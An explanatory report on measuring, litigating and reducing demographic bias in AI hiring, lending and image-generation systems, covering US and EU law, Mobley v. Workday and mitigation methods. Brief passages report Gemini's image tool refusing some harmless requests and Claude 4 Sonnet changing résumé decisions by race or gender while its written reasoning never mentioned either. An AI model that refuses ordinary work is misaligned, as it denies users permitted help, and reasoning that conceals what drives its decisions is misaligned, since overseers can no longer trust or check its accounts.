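The study also reports that newer versions were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but the evidence for this is weak. The typical spread between prompts rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points, but each prompt had only 20 images per occupation. When half the people a model draws are men, chance alone produces a spread of about 11 points between batches of 20. That spread is smaller when nearly all are men, so a model that became more balanced would also look more sensitive to wording.

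These versions are older than the leading commercial generators, one of which did better in a small comparison. For five strongly stereotyped occupations, 68.5% of the people in OpenAI's GPT-image-1 pictures were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. That test used one prompt and 100 images.

A model may also exaggerate a real majority. If it always draws the most likely person, it will never draw a male nurse, because most nurses are women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated images, contains pictures that Midjourney made from the names of 67 occupations. Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of these occupations. Official figures exist for eight of the 11, and in seven of those eight, women's share of workers is above the average for all jobs.

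### Invented workers and names

Language models exaggerate in the same way when they generate fictional people. Van der Linden and colleagues generated more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every worker the same gender.

An average across jobs can completely hide a model's exaggeration of existing gender imbalances. If women hold 80% of one job and 20% of another of the same size, a model that makes the first all female and the second all male still gets the overall share right at 50%. To detect this, van der Linden and colleagues used regression to compare the generated share in each occupation with the real one. Their method separates a shift, which raises or lowers a group's share in every occupation, from exaggeration, which raises its share where it is already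 high and lowers it where it is low.

Black workers were under-represented by an average of nine percentage points, a large part of their actual share of most occupations. GPT-4 concentrated them in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. Hispanic workers were over-represented, but often in one role. For example, 99.9% of the housekeepers Gemini generated were Hispanic.

Some errors ran against stereotypes. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models portrayed most chefs as women. Gemini portrayed 78% of engineers as women, compared with 15% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that attempts to increase diversity went too far. They didn't test this explanation, but it would account for errors in this direction.

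American demographic categories miss some of the most important social divisions in other countries. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to generate names for Indian workers in various occupations. They counted surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects because of historic exclusion. These surnames made up 7.6% to 11.3% of the names, depending on the model, although the two groups make up about 29% of India's population.

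Part of that gap may arise because few people from these groups hold the jobs the study covered, in fields such as medicine, law and computing. If so, a workforce benchmark would be lower than 29%. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to caste. But no plausible benchmark could explain the gap in names by sex. At most 0.24% of the orthopaedic surgeons had female names, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists.

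Roy and colleagues then had the same models score résumés that differed only in the name, and found no statistically significant effect of caste. Some individual scores differed widely. One model gave the same résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". But the researchers picked out such pairs after seeing the results, and some of the differences favoured the protected groups. A model that rarely generates surgeons with Scheduled Caste surnames may still score real ones fairly, so an auditor can't substitute one test for the other.

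### Age and attractiveness

Women can appear as often as men but be shown in a narrower way. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. Age suits this kind of test because portrayals can be compared with a true value. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb whose ages were public, the women pictured were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, though the researchers could compare images with the census only by industry, because figures by age and sex weren't available for each occupation.

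They also tested whether a language model repeats the pattern. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Young women scored higher than young men, so the bias didn't harm women at every age.

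Attractiveness is harder to measure because there is no correct score to compare against. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Dennison and colleagues examined 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Three automated measures gave the lowest attractiveness scores to people described in the prompts as Black, Ethiopian or Nigerian.

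The measures might favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images. A constant preference for white faces would have produced the same gap in both, so it can't explain why the gap was larger in the generated images.

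The automated measures were less reliable for judging progress. By these measures, Midjourney's faces became more like ordinary people's between versions 6 and 8, but human raters thought the difference in attractiveness had grown. For all 23 generators with enough ratings, the raters found the generated faces more attractive than the photographs.

Such images may affect how people judge real applicants. In an experiment with 570 Americans, participants who had seen profiles with AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% of the same candidates for participants who had seen only real faces. The researchers had chosen especially attractive AI faces, so ordinary generated pictures may have a smaller effect.

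### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google withdrew its Gemini chatbot's feature for generating images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes historically inaccurate images that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people. Van der Linden and colleagues mention pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

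In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

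An audit that counted only how many groups appeared would have rated this feature highly, so auditors need at least three sets of prompts. For open requests, such as "a football player", they can compare the results with a benchmark. For requests that specify a group, such as "a Black teacher" or "a white veterinarian", every picture should show the person described. For historical scenes, the benchmark is who was actually there. Auditors should also count refusals for each group, because a count of finished pictures will miss them.

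## What the law makes of a disparity

In the United States, whether a measured disparity is illegal depends on how it arose. A disparate treatment claim usually requires proof that someone intended to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but an employer can defend a neutral practice with unequal effects by justifying it.

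The hypothetical tool that prefers applicants from north of a river could fall under either theory. If an employer chose that preference to keep out Black applicants, the employer would be liable for disparate treatment even though the tool never receives anyone's race. If the tool learned the preference from past callbacks and nobody intended the result, a rejected Black applicant would normally have to argue disparate impact.

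### The three steps of an impact case

The Supreme Court recognised impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was significantly related to doing the work, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that disputes how agencies have applied the doctrine, sets out the steps in the statute:

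1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well.

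The tool in the river example has an impact ratio of 0.59. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since *z* is 2.7, and address is clearly the cause of the gap. The employer might answer that people who live nearby are late less often. The applicant could then propose asking everyone whether they can reliably arrive by 6 a.m., and try to show that the answers predict lateness as well as address does, with a smaller racial gap.

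Statistics matter at all three steps, but no single threshold decides a case. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the Court had never framed the test as a "rigid mathematical formula". The disparity has to be large enough to suggest that the practice caused it. A court can find disparate impact even when the ratio of selection rates is above the four-fifths threshold, or reject a claim when the ratio is below it.

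A large disparity can also fail as evidence of discrimination because it compares the wrong groups. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough because the workers had to identify the specific hiring practices responsible.

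### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the theory from their enforcement work. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the theory from its Title VI rules, which cover organisations that receive federal money.

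The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 provides a constitutional argument for this policy. The office argues that an employer that fears liability for a statistical gap will be tempted to close it by making decisions based on race, and that the Constitution doesn't allow the government to create that pressure. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

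The opinion doesn't treat the whole impact provision as void. Instead, it interprets the provision as a way of uncovering practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and sets three limits:

- An employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity.
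- The alternative must be just as effective, with no greater cost or burden. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under this interpretation, the employer in the river example would probably win at the second step just by giving a plausible account of punctuality. The EEOC's guidelines instead call for a validation study with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office considers this much stricter requirement unlawful.

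*Griggs* is the main problem for the Office's argument. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, saying Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts look suspicious, but the Court didn't base its decision on them.

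More recent rulings better support the Office. In 2015 the Supreme Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested on a statistical disparity alone. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the Office's opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

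Until the Court does so, or Congress changes Title VII, the statute remains in force. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges, and Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it. Workers can still bring private lawsuits, and states can enforce their own laws. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, and it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination.

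The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as a blow to "diversity quotas". Economists who advise employers told Bloomberg Government that companies should keep collecting data because they will need it if somebody sues. The economists had seen fewer new clients ask for broad audits in recent years, so the policy change may reduce testing even where the legal risk remains.

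### Housing and lending

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Among other safeguards, the Court required plaintiffs to prove that a particular policy caused the disparity and said defendants must be able to explain the valid interests the policy serves. Federal agencies can decline to bring such cases, but they can't overrule the decision. The Act also covers home loans, so a mortgage applicant can use it to challenge a lender's model.

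The legal basis for impact claims is weaker for car loans, credit cards and other lending, where the main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that Act allows them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Act, long accepted impact claims but in November 2025 proposed to remove them. Both Acts still prohibit disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of a proxy input to exclude a group.

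### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case about AI hiring concerns Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017 and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

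Workday argued that federal discrimination law didn't cover it because it only supplies software. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court asked before a 2024 hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. On Workday's argument, nobody might be liable for this deliberate use of a racial proxy if the employers didn't know what the tool did.

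In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of employers because they had allegedly delegated the traditional job of rejecting applicants to its tools. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use the tools in a discriminatory way.

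In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over opt into the age claim against Workday as a group, called a collective. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants as a unified policy, so the question of whether that policy has a disparate impact on older people has the same answer for everyone in the group. The standard at this stage was lenient, and the court relied mainly on plausible allegations. The immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case.

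Several rulings followed in 2026:

- On 6 March the court held that the federal age discrimination law allows impact claims by job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.
- On 22 June the court allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. If the plaintiffs prove their case, Workday will be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are, explain Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.
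- The June ruling also allowed a disability claim based on proxy inputs. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave and from patterns that suggest treatment. The court had dismissed an earlier version because it contained no facts about how this would happen. It has not decided whether Workday's tools use such signals.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings that Workday made on 10 November. The company wants to break up the group pursuing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also opposes proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age group. It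 says the three features at issue came from two companies, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

The filings also show that the plaintiffs are far from measuring an age gap. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs could try to infer ages from graduation dates (Mobley's résumé lists a 1995 graduation), but errors in the inferred ages could distort the result.

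Workday's comparison is weak evidence too. Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But most job applications end that way, so a feature could lower older applicants' chances from 10% to 5% and the people it rejected would still describe the same experience. A useful test would compare the scores and later progress of older and younger applicants to the same jobs.

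The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the age group, the group's members will have to pursue their claims individually, and few people could afford to do that over a single rejected application.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Kim and Eisler disagree with the many legal scholars who think that AI makes discrimination harder to challenge because nobody can see how a complex model reaches its decisions. They point out that people's reasoning is also hidden, and that courts developed disparate impact law to judge such decisions by their results.

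The argument rests on three properties of algorithms. Algorithms are consistent, applying the same criteria to everyone, so a pattern in the results is easier to attribute to the system. They are replicable, so an expert can run them again with altered inputs. They are also "flat", meaning that each is one fixed process, while a human decision mixes reasoning, culture and prejudice.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for Wal-Mart challenged its practice of leaving pay and promotion decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million claims proceed as a class because the women hadn't identified a common way in which thousands of managers used their discretion. If an employer uses a single algorithm instead, the algorithm can be that common practice. The employer's defence also has to be more specific, because it must explain why the job requires the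 algorithm's inputs and weights. An applicant can then test an alternative on the same data.

The argument is convincing for one fixed model that makes decisions on its own. It is less convincing for a product like Workday's if customers do configure the features differently and recruiters make the final choice, because there may then be hundreds of practices to examine. Language models are also less consistent than the argument implies, as the unstable shortlists in Ul Haq and colleagues' study show. Kim and Eisler reply that results remain stable across large numbers of cases even when single answers vary, which is usually enough to measure an average gap.

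They accept that plaintiffs haven't yet benefited much, and blame a lack of data. An applicant can't challenge a model without knowing that an employer used it, and can't rerun a model that the vendor keeps secret. On this view, applicants need better access to information more than they need new definitions of discrimination.

### Duties to disclose and to test

Some newer laws require disclosure of part of that information. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios, while the Colorado and California laws focus on what the affected person is told.

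Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. It would have required employers that use high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. A narrower law, SB 26-189, replaces it on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and the correction of errors instead of that general duty. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies to decisions organisations make with AI.

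New rules under California's privacy law take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two sets of rules, both of which cover employment, lending, housing, education and health care:

| | Colorado | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue |
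| The tool's role in the decision | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Replaces human judgement |
| Before the decision | Notice that the organisation uses the tool | Notice that also explains how the tool works and any right to opt out |
| Afterwards | After an unfavourable decision, an explanation of the tool's role and a way to correct inaccurate personal data | On request, an account of how the tool used the person's data |

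California also requires a business to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer. Employers are exempt when they use a tool only to assess whether applicants can do a job, provided that the tool works for this purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exemption will therefore want a bias audit to support it.

Neither an explanation nor a correction shows how a whole group fared. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool gave weight to a gap in employment, but not that it rejected disabled applicants twice as often as others. California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, address group outcomes more directly. They make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and require employers to keep records from automated systems for four years.

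The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them, even if no one has complained. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people organisations will use the system on. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must limit the risk of a feedback loop. The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so providers still have to choose how to measure a disparity and how large a disparity to tolerate.

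These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Existing European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

### When a close proxy is direct discrimination in Europe

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination, but almost never direct discrimination, by showing that a practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe, but that argument would not help if the discrimination were direct.

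Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that some unintended algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, because European law doesn't require intent. Most writing on algorithms has assumed that such bias is indirect. The EU's Court of Justice has long treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination because it considers pregnancy and sex, though distinct, to be "inextricably linked".

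Weerts and colleagues propose a two-part test for direct discrimination by models. Proxy capacity requires an inextricable link between the input and the protected characteristic, and proxy use requires the input to have a significant influence on the person's worse result. If a model has a perfect proxy for sex among its inputs but its output doesn't depend on it, nobody has suffered direct discrimination through that input.

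Courts disagree about how close the link between a criterion and a protected characteristic must be. British judges look for "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy was direct discrimination because it disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64.

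The Court of Justice has gone further, holding that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief at work can be direct religious discrimination, because some religions require visible clothing such as a headscarf. Such a ban also affects people who wear large political badges, so the correspondence between the ban and religion isn't exact. In *Jyske Finans*, however, the Court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

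Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases depend on whether the person would have met the criterion "but for" the protected characteristic. By that test, playing football in the delivery company example would not be close enough to sex, because women play football too and a man doesn't play simply because he is a man. A model that used it would be open to a claim of indirect discrimination, which the company could try to justify. But two weak proxies can be close enough when combined. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, only men can both have attended it and be above a certain age.

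The "but for" approach requires imagining the same person with a different race or sex. Philosophers and social scientists dispute whether this makes sense, since race and sex shape so much of a life. Courts have also not adopted the approach as a complete test. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their framework as a way to find warning signs, and say that passing it doesn't rule out discrimination.

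Their example from a standard dataset of American incomes shows why an auditor looking for such signs should examine individual categories. The overall association between sex and household relationship is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, but almost everyone in the category "husband" is male and almost everyone in the category "wife" is female, because that is what the words mean. Everyone born in Laos is also in the same racial category, but they make up only 23 of the 48,842 people in the dataset, and after *Jyske Finans* a court would be unlikely to accept the link between birthplace and race.

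## Reducing a disparity and checking that the fix holds

An organisation that has confirmed a gap has to find out which part of its process causes it before choosing a remedy. Suppose an employer's software filters out applicants with a break in employment, leaving 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. A model then advances half of each group, so 40 men and 30 women go forward, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer has to change the filter, because the model already advances men and women at the same rate and retraining it to do so would not narrow the gap.

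### From a confirmed gap to a decision

The work usually goes in this order:

1. Check the data for wrong group labels, duplicate records and missing outcomes, then recalculate the gap.
2. Compare selection rates before and after each filter, score, cut-off and human review, to find the stage where the gap opens.
3. Judge whether that stage serves its purpose. If a score doesn't predict job performance, the employer has no accuracy to protect and can drop it. If it does, the law may still favour an alternative with a smaller disparity.
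4. Change the system, restrict it or withdraw it. A lender could restrict a model by letting it approve loans but not refuse them, and sending the other applications to staff.

The people who built a model shouldn't make this decision alone, since their employer usually judges them on the model's performance. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders handle the problem, and found that a lender's business side generally decides while its fair lending staff only advise. It is safer to make one senior person responsible for both the performance and the disparity, and to require that person to reply in writing to the auditor's advice.

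The record should list the model's inputs, its performance, the test results, the alternatives considered and the reasons for rejecting them. Lenders already put most of this in memos for regulators. The record should also state who decided, how much performance they were willing to lose, and when the next test is due.

### Changing the data, the target or the training

Dropping an input is the simplest change, but it fails when other inputs carry the same information. Changing the target works when the target causes the disparity, as in the hospital system where predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the highest-risk group. This requires finding a better measure and collecting data on it.

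Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose caseworkers reviewed 100 past applications from each of two groups and sent 60 from group A and 40 from group B for investigation. If the decision had nothing to do with group, each group would have had 50. The usual weight is the expected count divided by the actual one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |
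| Not investigated | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |

In the weighted data, both groups have an investigation rate of 50%. The finished model can make decisions without data on anyone's group. But if group A really did make more mistakes, the model learns something false from the weights. The weights also balance only the training data, so the gap can return when different people apply.

A developer can instead constrain the training by adding a penalty for the gap:

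$$\text{total loss}=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{gap}$$

Suppose one model has an error of 20% and a gap of 10 points, and another has an error of 21% and a gap of 4 points. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals (error plus *λ* times the gap) are 21 and 21.4, so training favours the first model. If *λ* is 0.5, they are 25 and 23, so it favours the second. The choice of *λ* therefore determines how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The developer also needs group labels, and a gap that is small in training may be larger in use. The pymetrics models had a constraint of this kind, yet some positions still had adverse impact.

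### Moving the cut-off

A hypothetical lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 60 | 40 | 95% |
| 60 to 69 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Below 60 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

It can leave its cut-off at 70, lower it for everyone, or lower it only for group B:

| Cut-off | Approved, A and B | Impact ratio | Expected defaults |
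|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 60 and 40 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 60 for everyone | 80 and 60 | 0.75 | 13 |
| 70 for A, 60 for B | 60 and 60 | 1.00 | 9 |

Separate cut-offs close the gap completely, with fewer defaults than lowering the cut-off for everyone. But the lender refuses an applicant from group A who scores 65 and approves one from group B with the same score, because of their groups. If the groups are racial, that is disparate treatment under US law. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly barred employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex.

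The law is less clear when a developer uses group data to build a model that applies one rule to everyone. Fagan summarises the disagreement among legal scholars. Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias aren't discrimination, while Jason Bent argues that race-aware methods need the same legal justification as affirmative action.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose each wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants and makes no other errors. One rejects 80 qualified women and 20 qualified men, and the other rejects 50 of each. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls this multiplicity and concludes that reducing a disparity doesn't always lower accuracy.

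A search for a less discriminatory alternative takes advantage of this:

1. Before starting, choose the measures of performance and disparity, and decide how much performance the organisation can lose.
2. Train many candidates with different inputs, settings and training data.
3. Discard those that perform too badly, and those that create or worsen a serious gap for another group.
4. Pick the candidate with the smallest disparity, and test it on data that played no part in the search.

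The last step matters because some of a thousand candidates will look fair by luck on any one set of applicants.

In this hypothetical search, the lender's current model is A:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 0.72 |
| B | 79.9% | 0.78 |
| C | 79.6% | 0.84 |
| D | 79.0% | 0.76 |
| E | 78.5% | 0.90 |

Nobody should choose D, because C is both more accurate and less discriminatory. The choice among the others depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A lender that accepts no loss keeps A, one that accepts a loss of half a percentage point picks C, and one that accepts a loss of two points picks E.

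*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimal stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of training another. This addresses sceptics' objection that the search could go on forever because the next model might always be better.

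### The dispute over lost accuracy

In 2020, the lending platform Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test Upstart's model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates, and that the firm found an alternative model likely to narrow the gap. Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm recommended a procedure for future models rather than that alternative. Upstart accepted most of the procedure, including a test before every update and a search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. Upstart and the firm never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative may lose.

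Models A and C in the table above illustrate the disagreement. If the lender measured A's accuracy on 10,000 applicants, the 95% interval runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. C's accuracy falls inside that interval, so C is a viable replacement under Relman Colfax's approach. Upstart compares the two models directly. Suppose their predictions differ for 300 of those applicants, and A is right about 170 of them and C about 130. McNemar's test gives 5.1, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so C is significantly less accurate than A.

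Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether a loss of 0.4 points matters to the business. Relman Colfax argues that a statistically significant loss can still be too small to matter, and that a lender can't plausibly reject an alternative over a loss it ignores elsewhere. Some lenders, for example, let performance deteriorate by 5% before they consider a model unacceptable. Upstart replies that it relies on money from outside lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

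The consistency argument is strong against any lender that tolerates such deterioration. The interval is a weaker guide because it widens as the test sample shrinks. With only 1,000 applicants, it would run from 77.5% to 82.5%, and even model E would qualify. An organisation can avoid this by setting its tolerance in advance in practical terms, such as extra defaults per thousand loans. Requiring exactly equal performance would rule out most alternatives, because developers have usually tuned the existing model to maximise performance on that measure. Relman Colfax concede that a court might still require equal performance.

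### What lenders do in practice

Black and colleagues found a designated fair lending unit at every regulated institution in their study, and almost all the participants there believed they had to test models for discrimination, but practices varied widely. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain the model. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

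Other firms accepted no loss. One participant described modellers whose baseline scored 0.50 and who would reject alternatives scoring 0.48 or 0.49 on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Another said modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in a different measure meaningful.

Many lenders also keep race and sex data away from the people who build models, for fear of disparate treatment claims. At some, the modellers can't see the test results either. One engineer said they "would just be told to change the model", without knowing how. One lender gives its modellers an automated tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because with enough attempts they could tune the model to the hidden data.

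Participants said they worried more about government examinations than about lawsuits. This worry led firms to test regularly, but it also encouraged them to focus on satisfying examiners. Some searched mainly to document that they had searched, and testing focused on race and sex even though the law covers other characteristics. The motive may now be weaker, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The sample was not representative and included no small institutions. Participants may also have described their own compliance work generously.

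### Instructions, anonymous text and edits inside language models

An employer that uses a language model through a vendor's service can't reweight the model's training data. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes instructions in the prompt as one of the few remedies left. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

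In bare prompts, the instructions brought racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, although the instructions remained in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Making these models reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the bias back.

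Reading a model's reasoning didn't expose the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

Later tests also give little support to prompting. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking models for their reasons nor adding a statement in favour of diversity reliably reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking 18 models for their reasons tended to increase bias, though the effect differed between models.

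Removing names leaves other cues to an applicant's background. In Chen and Xiao's study, models usually recognised that background from community work and interests. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, and the models they tested favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Their own remedy changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for otherwise similar texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u* associated with race, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every set of activations *v* to that midpoint:

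$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

If the texts about white people average 3 along this direction and those about Black people average 1, every text ends up at 2. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, including the one with alumni groups, and usually to below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model. The evidence for this edit is much better than the evidence for any instruction. But the edit requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide, and the study covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, mostly without job descriptions.

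The edit may also leave demographic information in the model. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that switch gender inside an older model, Llama-2-7B. After the standard edits, a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. The paper's own method lowered this to 63%, but it also reduced how well people's professions could be recovered by 6.7 points. These figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's method, which neutralises a gender signal instead of replacing it.

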